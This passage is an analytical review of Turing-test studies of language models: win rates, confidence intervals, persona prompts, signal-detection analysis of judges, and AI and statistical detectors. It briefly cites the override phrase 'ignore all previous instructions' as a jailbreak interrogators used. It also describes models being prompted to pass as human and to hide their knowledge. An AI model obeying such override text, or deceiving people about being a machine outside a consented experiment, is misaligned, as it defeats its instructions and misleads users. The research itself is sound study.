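### Intervals for the published counts

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won 185 games out of 254, a win rate of 0.728. The simplest 95% confidence interval for a win rate *p* over *n* games is:

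*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here 0.728 × 0.272 is about 0.198. Dividing by 254 and taking the square root gives 0.028, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.055. The interval runs from about 67% to 78%. The same calculation for LLaMa-3.1 with a persona gives the other rows:

| Machine and interrogators | Games won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, everyone | 185 of 254 | 72.8% | 67.4–78.3% |
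| LLaMa-3.1, everyone | 139 of 247 | 56.3% | 50.1–62.5% |
| LLaMa-3.1, students | 49 of 108 | 45.4% | 36.0–54.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1, online workers | 90 of 139 | 64.7% | 56.8–72.7% |

GPT-4.5's result is clear under any rule based only on whether interrogators beat chance. LLaMa's combined figure of 56% is much less informative, because it matches neither group's rate. Students picked LLaMa slightly less than half the time, and online workers picked it nearly two-thirds of the time. The gap is 19 points, with an interval from about 7 to 32, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The combined figure depends on how many games each group played. If students had played three games for every one played by online workers, the same rates would have averaged almost exactly 50%.

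The students' result also illustrates the null-result problem. Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass because 45% was not significantly below chance. They report a p-value of 0.08, though the counts and their own test statistic imply about 0.17. Neither is significant by the usual standard. But the 90% interval runs from 37.5% to 53.3%, and its lower end is outside a 10-point margin around 50%, so the students may have been able to spot LLaMa more than 60% of the time. With a 15-point margin, LLaMa would pass. The 108 games seem too few to settle whether it did.

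All of these intervals assume that the games are independent, which isn't true if one interrogator plays several. Suppose Ruth always picks whoever makes more typing errors. Four games with her mostly repeat the same information about Ruth, so they reveal less about the machine than four games with different people would. Treating her games as independent makes the interval too narrow.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of games per interrogator and *r* measures how similar one person's verdicts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each interrogator plays four games and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. Then 240 games would give only as much information as 150 independent ones, and the interval should be about 1.26 times as wide.

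Jones and Bergen's design avoids some of this repetition. Each participant questioned witnesses in four games, but met GPT-4.5 with its persona in only one and LLaMa with its persona in another. But each participant also served as the human witness in four games, so one student who wrote very dull replies could have given the same machine several wins. A confidence interval for interrogators' accuracy over all 1,023 games has to allow for both repeated interrogators and repeated witnesses.

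Their article doesn't give a value of *r* for witnesses, so the size of the correction is unknown. Even with a design effect of 1.6, GPT-4.5's interval would be about 66% to 80%, still well above 50%. LLaMa's combined interval would include 50% again if it were just 2% wider.

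## What happens when lay judges question a machine and a person

The first large experiments with language models were two-party tests. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played Human or Not, an online game in which each player chatted for two minutes with another person or a language model playing a character. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players correctly judged whether their partner was human in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those against a bot.

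In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) let the public question OpenAI's GPT-4 under many different prompts. With the best prompt, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. The rate was 20% for the older GPT-3.5, slightly below ELIZA's 22%.

For the next test, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 people online to play one game each and gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 an updated version of the best prompt. Players judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67%. GPT-3.5, which had earlier done no better than ELIZA, reached 50%. The updated prompt may not explain the whole rise, because the players were different too. The 2025 version of the study, published under the same title by Jones, Rathi and colleagues, added a group of students, who judged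 GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people 71%.

Questioning a person as well as a machine should make an interrogator's job easier, because she can compare the two directly. With only one witness, she has to compare it with her own idea of how people chat.

### Five minutes with two witnesses

For their three-party experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The students were 21 on average and the workers were 39. Jones and Bergen didn't choose either group for its knowledge of AI, so the interrogators were lay judges in a loose sense.

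The interrogator had both conversations side by side and wrote first in each. After five minutes, or sooner if she had made up her mind, she picked the witness she thought was human, rated her confidence and gave a reason. Nobody told her whether she was right, so she had no feedback to learn from. In a typical game, she and each witness exchanged about eight messages in a little over four minutes. She therefore asked each witness roughly four questions, about as many as Hunsberger estimated for the judges at the Royal Society.

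Over 1,023 games, the machines won this often:

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
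| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

The students did better than the online workers against every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test each other on things they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. That may explain part of the difference, but the students were also better at identifying ELIZA as a machine, which hardly requires local knowledge. They may simply have been paying more attention.

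The bottom two rows show perhaps the strangest result. GPT-4o was a language model that could write essays and computer programs, but without a persona it won no more often than ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 without its persona also wasn't significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

### What the persona prompt adds

The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) counts 21 words in this prompt and 187 in the one with the persona. Both versions also came with the rules of the game and recent news. The persona prompt added a description of the introverted 19-year-old and of how he or she types.

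Without the persona description, the two models did about equally well, with win rates of 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. The persona raised GPT-4.5's rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4.5's 73% therefore depended on both the prompt and the model, which was evidently better than LLaMa at playing the persona.

Some of the instructions are meant to hide what the model knows. The prompt in the 2024 test told GPT-4 not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and maths. To pass as human, a model that can answer in twenty languages or multiply large numbers instantly has to avoid doing so, much as Turing's machine had to get some sums wrong.

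In that test, two interrogators interpreted slow replies in opposite ways. One was completely sure that GPT-4 was human, partly because it seemed to have needed time to google Addis Ababa, but the software was delaying its replies. The other was completely sure that a real person was an AI, because the replies were slow and the witness wouldn't say where they grew up.

The researchers also learned what convinces people from earlier games, and they revised the 2024 prompt after reading the transcripts and verdicts. Before the three-party experiments, they tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that did best. They ran new games for the main results, so this selection didn't inflate the win rates. But the model had instructions based on what had worked before, and the human witnesses had no such coaching.

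In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how. Jones and Bergen still don't think the prompt spoils the result. They argue that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that engineers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Researchers have already started on such training. *HAL* (2026) used a language model to compare the two witnesses in 557 of Jones and Bergen's games and give its reasons for picking one, then used the resulting 2,735 reasons to work out which traits to train for.

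This seems a good defence of the claim that an AI system passed, if the system includes its prompt. It's a weaker defence of the model alone, because the plain prompt also stated the goal exactly, and the model usually failed to reach it.

### What the interrogators asked

In 61% of the three-party games, the interrogator made small talk, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day. In half of them, she asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried out a joke. Interrogators asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games. In 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the look of the chat window. Only 12% of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning. (The figures add up to more than 100% because one game could include several approaches.)

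Turing's examples, the sum and the chess problem, would belong to that 12%. He seems to have expected something closer to an examination than most of these interrogators conducted.

Judges were most often right when they did something odd, like hitting random keys or typing nonsense words. Another successful approach was a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". But few judges tried either approach, and those who thought of it may have been better interrogators anyway. Because the questions weren't assigned at random, we can't tell how much the questions themselves helped.

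Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least successful approaches. In the 2024 test, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, one of the better rates. One explanation is that newer models had become better at talking about love or the wind on one's face. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 figure comes from two-party games and includes games with ELIZA and with real people.

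Judges in 2024 were also usually right when they asked about logic or maths, with an accuracy of 78%. In the three-party games, students asked more of these questions than the online workers did, while the workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. This difference in questions doesn't explain why the students did better, because they were more accurate than the workers with all but one of the approaches that Jones and Bergen compared.

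The reasons people gave for their verdicts broadly resembled their questions. Linguistic style was the most common reason, followed by how the conversation flowed, at 23%. One interrogator complained that a witness "kept avoiding questions". Many could report only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. One interrogator picked the witness who had made an error, reasoning that this was more human.

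So ignorance was fairly good evidence that a witness was human. That makes the persona sensible, but it also means a witness could improve its score by seeming to know less. Other researchers have since given the same transcripts to AI judges, as in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026).

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

A conversation longer than five minutes might expose a machine that can imitate a person for only a few messages. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with a 15-minute limit and 205 new online workers, who played 396 games. Interrogators could no longer stop early, and they typically exchanged 22 messages with each witness, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it with the same persona.

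| Machine | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model with persona | 75.5% (GPT-4.5) | 59.3% (GPT-5) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 64.7% | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 16.8% |

Both language models passed again. They would also pass the stricter non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points, because the 90% intervals for their win rates lie entirely above 40%. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50%.

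All three rates fell, though. The first row doesn't show the effect of the extra time, because the model changed as well. LLaMa and ELIZA stayed the same, and their rates fell by 9 and 11 points. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, but their average of about 10 points would be unlikely by chance (p of about 0.02, if the games are treated as independent). The second group of workers may also have differed from the first, perhaps because people had become more used to chatbots by then.

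The earlier games are weak evidence in the same direction, since interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in five-minute games than in shorter ones. I think these numbers mean that more time helps a little, but that ten more minutes are not enough to expose a good imitation.

### One mistake in 37 games

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result in New Zealand, where 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in games between a computer and a human. Even with so few games, the true accuracy is unlikely to be below about 86%. The man-and-woman game was evidently much harder, since only 16 of 37 interrogators got it right.

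Each interrogator sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness. She first practised on a dummy program that repeated a few stock lines, such as a cheer for New Zealand's rugby team. After deciding, she stuck a note marked "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other, and left the room. There was no time limit, and games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for games with the man and woman.

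Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier two-party results to the lack of a time limit in their test. The 15-minute replication counts against this explanation. In New Zealand, 22 of the 37 games with the computer ended within about 14 minutes, and in at least 21 of those the interrogator correctly identified the machine. Jones and Bergen's online workers had more time than that, but were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa.

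Temtsin and colleagues also found no relation between the length of a game and whether the verdict was right. This is weak evidence either way, because interrogators made only one mistake in the computer games, which leaves almost nothing to compare. They also chose when to stop, so easy games would tend to be short.

The replication can't show whether the model, the prompt or the setting made the difference, but comparing the five-minute games helps narrow it down. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of its games, while GPT-4-Turbo won one of 37, or about 3%. Most of that gap also appears within Jones and Bergen's own results, where GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.5, won only 17% of its games against students when it had no persona. An older model, a plainer prompt and student interrogators are therefore enough to lower the win rate from 73% to 17% under the same time limit. That leaves only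 about 14 points for everything else, and some of those could be due to chance because the samples are so small.

GPT-4-Turbo was prompted to write in formal language, make frequent grammatical errors and seldom end a reply with a question. This gave it a persona of sorts, but one unlikely to help much, because formal sentences full of mistakes would be odd in a student's chat. Temtsin and colleagues also don't mention any delay built into the software. If the replies appeared almost at once, an interrogator could have identified the machine without reading them.

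The setting probably mattered too. Someone who has come to a laboratory, practised the task and sat down alone to do it once is likely to concentrate harder than someone playing several games at home for pay. No experiment has varied the setting while keeping the model and prompt the same, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

### A Finnish test without a time limit

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. It combined a newer model (OpenAI's GPT-5.2), a casual persona and unlimited time. They expected the judges to identify the model because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and because spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language.

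The 36 participants played online, each judging one game and serving as the human witness in another. A judge typed a question, saw both answers together, chose the one that seemed more human and explained why. After at least three questions, she gave a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, though the average judge asked only about five questions.

Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Leaving out the undecided ones, judges were right 52% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 69%. That interval is too wide to show that they were only guessing, but it is well below the 97% in New Zealand.

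The model wrote its own persona after the researchers described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details and occasionally dodges a question. The prompt's stated aim is to be credible as an ordinary person, not to seem intelligent or helpful. This is some evidence against Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out for themselves what would make them seem human, at least for a newer model asked to think about it.

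Two features of the design helped the machine. The answers appeared together, so judges couldn't use response speed to tell them apart. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, with an instruction to match it. Both features removed clues that have little to do with the quality of a conversation, but Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they don't know how much matching the lengths affected the outcome.

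They scored each approach by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. A score of 1 means that every verdict was right, and 0 means as many wrong as right. The final verdicts scored (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. For the verdicts after each question, the three commonest approaches came out like this:

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
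|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |

Judges who based their verdicts on the witnesses' language were wrong more often than right. In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One witness recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think. The judge decided that the second witness was human because it left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form, but it was the machine.

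In 23 verdicts, judges gave colloquial Finnish as their reason for thinking a witness was human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. The judges knew colloquial Finnish well, but they wrongly assumed that a language model couldn't write it.

### What a high score measures

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. More precisely, they think it measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person and not her idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can beat real people, who don't always behave as others expect.

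The study's results are fairly strong evidence that the win rate doesn't mainly measure intelligence. If it did, GPT-4o should have easily beaten ELIZA, and adding 166 words about slang and shyness to GPT-4.5's prompt should not have doubled its score. The prompt didn't make the model more intelligent, and parts of it asked the model to seem less intelligent.

They argue, however, that simple tricks alone can't explain the models' wins, because a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This doesn't seem to follow. If an interrogator chooses whichever witness makes more typing errors, a machine can win by making more of them than the person does, even in a three-party test. The Finnish judges had a real person's answer in front of them and still chose the machine because of its slang.

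But the tricks only work if the program has some ability. A missing comma wouldn't help a program that lost track of the conversation after two messages. GPT-4.5 also gained twice as much as LLaMa from the same persona, so the score partly reflects how well a model can stay in character while answering whatever it is asked. A fraudster could use that skill, even if it isn't the one Turing had in mind.

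Machines have also passed as human mainly in typed conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test with spoken conversation, in which listeners judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English. They judged no machine to be human more than 38% of the time, and the figure for GPT-4o was 26%. Machines may be catching up in video. *Половината хора решиха, че говорят с човек*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that 48% of people who talked in live video to Griffin, a model from the company Tavus, thought it was a real person. The same article puts the best earlier system at 2%. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and all judged one another, and the people still sometimes took models for humans.

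Small talk reveals very little about what the strongest systems can do in other fields. An interrogator who spent five minutes asking a system about its weekend would learn nothing about whether it could prove a theorem, and a system playing someone bad at maths would hide any ability it had.

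## How well judges can tell, and what their errors mean

Ruth, the invented bus driver, may misjudge a hidden partner because she can't tell people from machines, or because she can tell them apart fairly well but is so reluctant to call anyone a machine that she judges most machines to be human. Her percentage of right answers doesn't distinguish between these causes, at least when she judges one witness at a time.

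### Separating skill from trust

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint tone in noise, gives each of these a number. It starts from two rates. *H* is the share of human witnesses that the judge calls human, and *F* is the share of machine witnesses that she calls human. Then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

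The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The formulas assume that every witness gives the judge an impression of humanness, whose strength varies from one conversation to the next. People give a stronger impression on average than machines do, and *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The judge says "human" whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold, and *c* is that threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative *c* means the judge leans towards saying "human".

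Suppose Ruth calls 80% of people and 50% of machines human. Her *d′* is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and her *c* is −0.42. After reading about a chatbot scam, she becomes suspicious and calls only 50% of people and 20% of machines human. Her *c* rises to +0.42, but her *d′* is still 0.84, so she is no better at telling people from machines.

If half the witnesses were people and half were machines, Ruth would be right 65% of the time whether she was trusting or suspicious. If nine in ten were machines, she would be right 53% of the time when trusting and 77% when suspicious. Accuracy in a two-party test therefore depends on the mix of witnesses as well as on the judge.

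### AI interrogators that trusted almost everyone

In 1996 the psychologist Stuart Watt proposed an "inverted" Turing test, with a machine as the judge. Researchers at Université Paris Cité recently ran a live version, reported in *When machines judge humanness*. Seven language models from around spring 2025 served as judges, and each asked a hidden witness up to ten questions. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Each model played the witness once with a short instruction to act human and once with a detailed persona, which Inc. Russia describes as a 21-year-old runner who likes playing the jazz trumpet.

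The interrogators correctly identified a machine in only three tests, out of 98 according to Agarwal (2026) in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*. They recognised the volunteers as human in 123 of 140 tests, according to *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian news report from Qubit. These totals fit the design, in which seven interrogators each faced 20 people (140 tests) and seven models twice (98 tests). If every verdict was either "human" or "machine", the interrogators judged the machine to be human in the other 95 tests.

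So *H* is 123 ÷ 140, or 0.879, and *F* is 95 ÷ 98, or 0.969. Their *z* values are 1.17 and 1.87, which gives:

*d′* = 1.17 − 1.87 = −0.70

*c* = −½ × (1.17 + 1.87) = −1.52

The large negative *c* reflects the interrogators' leaning towards "human". The negative *d′* is odder, because a judge who couldn't tell the witnesses apart would have a *d′* of about zero, however trusting it was. These interrogators did respond to some difference between people and machines, but they called the machines human more often than they called the people human.

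The estimate is rough because the interrogators caught only three machines. If they had caught six, *d′* would have been about −0.4. The 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to −0.1 even if the tests are treated as independent, which they weren't. But the direction of the error looks real, because the interrogators also rated how likely each witness was to be human. Those ratings, which don't depend on where the interrogators put the threshold, averaged 0.88 for the machines and 0.78 for the people.

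The persona seems to have made the interrogators worse at spotting machines. All three machines they caught had the short instruction, and Inc. Russia reports that overly neat, structured answers gave them away. The interrogators caught none of the 49 witnesses with the persona, so *d′* has no finite value without a correction, because *z* of 100% is infinite. With a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, *d′* is about −0.3 for the short instruction and −1.2 for the persona.

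Overall accuracy hides nearly all of this. The interrogators were right in 126 of 238 tests, or 53%, which looks like ordinary guessing.

### Reading the conversation instead of having it

*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, used transcripts from two-party games in which students had judged GPT-4o, when it had one particular persona prompt, to be human 77% of the time. Fifty new students from the same university read 50 transcripts each, and GPT-4o also judged the transcripts. The live interrogators had been right 64% of the time and the student readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o was right 49% of the time.

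Rathi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was a significantly worse judge than people, and less sensitive to the difference between human and machine behaviour. They reported accuracy separately for human and machine witnesses, which is enough to work out *d′* and *c*:

| Judge | People called human | Machines called human | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 40% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
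| Transcript readers | 73% | 47% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 75% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

By this measure GPT-4o was about as sensitive as the human readers. But it was much more inclined to classify witnesses as human, which lowered its accuracy because nearly two-thirds of the games had a machine witness. With a neutral threshold and equal numbers of human and machine witnesses, a *d′* of 0.73 would give an accuracy of about 64%.

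This result depends somewhat on the bell curves. A cruder measure, which averages a judge's accuracy on people and on machines, gives 58.5% for GPT-4o and 63% for the readers. GPT-4o may have been slightly worse at telling people from machines, but most of the gap in accuracy came from its bias.

The *d′* values in the table are also averages over very different machines, and a judge's sensitivity depends on the machine. The machine witness was either GPT-4o with one of nine prompts or ELIZA, an old keyword program. The readers identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. But when GPT-4o was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, they judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human. Their *d′* for that witness alone was about −0.4.

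The readers did nearly as well as the interrogators, which is surprising because they couldn't ask questions or see how long replies took. An earlier experiment, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), found readers 16 percentage points less accurate than interrogators, but the two groups came from different populations. Rathi and colleagues drew both from the same population. One explanation for their result is that the student readers would have asked much the same questions as the interrogators, so they lost little by not being able to ask their own. Another is that the interrogators failed to use their advantage because they didn't know which questions would distinguish a person from a machine.

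Reading 50 transcripts didn't help either. The readers got no feedback, and they were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning.

Asking their own questions can help judges a great deal against a weaker machine. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), people who read recorded conversations recognised humans as human 66% of the time and machines as machines 47% of the time. When judges used a phone app to put their own questions to a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo together, they were right every time, even when the human tried to pass for a machine. Some of this was too easy, because the model sometimes said it was an AI program and its replies differed from a person's in length and timing.

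Readers have done poorly with other kinds of text too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people reading social media discussions written by the language model Llama 3 identified them as AI-generated 56% of the time. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), which used written justifications for moral and other choices, readers did better than chance but were less than 75% accurate.

### Differences that are there but go unnoticed

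*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible explanations for these failures. In a failure of encoding, the text doesn't carry the difference. If twins write identical notes, for example, no reader can tell who wrote which. In a failure of readout, the text carries the difference but the judge doesn't extract it. If one twin always uses green ink, a colour-blind reader can't tell the notes apart, but someone else could. An ordinary Turing test gives the same score in both cases.

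They tried to separate the two by measuring the text and the judges independently. The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, in which someone reads a short story about, say, a lie or a sarcastic remark and explains why a character acted as they did. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so a judge couldn't find the machine by looking for mistakes in the reasoning. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5, models that have since been superseded.

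Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the pairs containing their own answers under the same instructions.

To measure how well the text alone distinguished human answers from machine ones, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on twelve features, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the differences within each pair. It identified the human answer in 98% of pairs with GPT-4 and 93% of pairs with GPT-5. So the answers were still easy to tell apart, though GPT-5's were a little closer to the human ones.

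The judges scored as follows:

| Judge and machine answers | *d′*, asked to find the AI | *d′*, asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's answers | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People, GPT-5's answers | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, its own answers | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5, its own answers | 2.09 | 2.01 |

In this design, *d′* compares how often judges answer "first" when the target came first with how often they do so when it came second. For a judge with no preference for either position, people's scores correspond to an accuracy of roughly 75% and 70% against GPT-4, and about 65% and 55% against GPT-5.

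GPT-5's own *d′* scores understate its accuracy. Each rate for each pair came from only four judgments, and Zhao and colleagues applied a correction for perfect scores that turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, so even a perfect judge would get a *d′* of only about 2.56. GPT-5 was probably right about 90% of the time, which is close to the classifier's accuracy.

The classifier outscored people by 20 or 30 points, which is good evidence that people missed useful information in the text. The effect of the instructions is also good evidence of this. When one answer is human and the other is AI, finding the human is logically the same task as finding the AI. Yet people did clearly better when asked to find the AI, and the instruction couldn't have changed what was in the text.

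The comparison isn't quite fair to people, however. The classifier learned from labelled pairs about the same eight stories, while each person saw a single pair and had no training. The result still shows that someone who knew what to look for could have told the answers apart. Zhao and colleagues chose the classifier's features from the judges' own explanations, so the features weren't obscure.

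### Looking for last year's machine

The clues people used were partly out of date. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and people correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers weren't noticeably longer, but could be distinguished by their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People made only weak use of those clues and still gave substantial weight to length.

Zhao and colleagues compared the weights that best predicted who wrote an answer with the weights that best predicted what the judges chose. Their index is 1 if the two sets match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For people trying to pick the human answer, the index fell from 0.70 with GPT-4 to 0.35 with GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it was 0.92.

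Old habits and better imitation probably both contributed to people's decline, but it's hard to say how much each did. The classifier's accuracy fell by only six points, which suggests the text was almost as informative as before. But its errors rose from about two pairs to nine, and a score so near the maximum can hide a larger loss of information.

People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better than others at identifying GPT-5's answers when asked to find the AI. They gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors and didn't rely on length in the same way as others did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that regular contact with chatbots keeps a judge's expectations current. That seems plausible, but the evidence is limited. Frequent users had no clear advantage when asked to find the human, or with GPT-4's answers under either instruction. They may also have differed from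 other people in unmeasured ways.

GPT-4's two scores show how easily a test can overstate a judge's skill. GPT-4 did better than chance when asked to pick the AI's answer, but it picked its own answer again when asked for the human's. It tended to choose the longer answer in both cases, so the 0.79 probably reflects a preference for long answers more than any ability to recognize its own writing.

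The explanations are less reliable than the choices, especially for GPT-5. Its explanations usually named features that did influence its choices, but sometimes got the direction of the influence wrong. For example, they gave an analytical tone as a sign of AI, when that tone actually made GPT-5 more likely to choose "human". People's explanations matched their choices better, which is some reassurance about the reasons interrogators give in live tests. GPT-5's errors are a reason to be careful with an AI judge that explains itself well.

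These were all single written answers, not conversations, and the instructions didn't ask the models to pass as human. The difference between human and model writing might be much smaller in a chat where the model plays a shy teenager.

### Programs that read the same chats

*Inverse Turing Bench* covers that case. It consists of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games. A program reads both conversations and says which had the human witness. The interrogators in those games had been right 54.6% of the time, and here is how two strong language models compared with them:

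| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the language models tested, and it needed no examples. It did almost as well without extended reasoning (77.6%) as with the maximum amount. Older and smaller models were often no better than chance, and GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time. The interrogators in Paris were also older models, so the poor results there are a poor basis for judging what newer ones can do.

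Like the human judges, the language models could barely tell machine from human when the machine was given the persona prompt. Their accuracy fell by about 36 points, more than people's did, though from a much higher level. Both seem to judge a witness largely by whether it comes across as a believable person, which is the impression the persona creates.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, relies instead on statistical patterns, chiefly how predictable each word would be to a language model. Given only the witnesses' messages, it was right in 89.4% of pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. Telling a model to be shy and use slang evidently changes these patterns less than it changes what the model says.

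But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. ELIZA's canned phrases lack the statistical patterns of text from a modern language model. GPTZero detects language models, not machines in general, so it might do equally badly against a future system built on other principles.

Watt hoped that making a machine the judge would show whether it understood minds as people do. GPTZero's performance makes that doubtful, because it judged better than either language model, apparently without any understanding of people.

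There is another reason for caution about all the programs' scores. The best judges came out after the models they were judging, and they may have met those models' writing in training. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of familiarity matters. Their simple classifiers beat people at judging sentences from conversations when they had trained on the same machines, but did slightly worse than people on machines they hadn't met. (The people had whole conversations to read.)

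Even so, other evidence suggests that language models leave traces in short texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI writing. The best, Pangram, almost never misclassified either kind. Its accuracy largely held on passages of under 50 words and on text that another program had reworded to look human.

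### What follows when lay judges fail

A judge who succeeds proves that the text carries a difference. A judge who fails doesn't prove that it carries none. This can be put exactly. Suppose half of the witnesses are machines, and let *D* measure how far apart the two sets of transcripts are, from 0 if they follow the same pattern to 1 if they never overlap. The best judge there could possibly be would then have an accuracy of:

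best accuracy = ½ + ½ × *D*

No judge can be more accurate than the best possible one, so if a judge has accuracy *a*, *D* must be at least 2*a* − 1. Lay judges who are right half the time therefore show only that *D* is at least zero, which is always true. GPTZero also judged the benchmark's transcripts one at a time and was right 77% of the time, so *D* was at least about 0.55. Roughly half of the machines' transcripts would have had to change before the two sets became indistinguishable.

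Lay judges who do worse than chance are more informative than those at chance, because reversing their verdicts gives better-than-chance accuracy. The benchmark interrogators' verdicts on machines with a persona would have been right 60% of the time if reversed.

In a live test, unlike with Zhao and colleagues' single answers, the interrogator can also fail by not asking the right questions. If she asks about the weekend and gets two ordinary replies, the transcript may contain no clue for any reader or detector to find, although one more question might have produced one. Her choice of questions can therefore lower *D*. Whether she would ask better questions if she knew how the machine worked is a separate matter from how well she reads the answers.

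The failure of lay judges still matters. It shows that a machine can pass for a person among people like them, under similar conditions, which is what counts if the worry is a fake friend or a fraudulent account. But the result depends on the audience as well as the machine. If chatbot users learned to notice punctuation, a machine's score would fall even if the machine stayed the same.

Successfully detecting a machine does not show that it lacks some ability. Every answer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had received full marks for explaining what a character was thinking. The classifier distinguished GPT-5's answers from the human ones largely by their punctuation and how few typing errors they had.

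## Whether judges should know about machines

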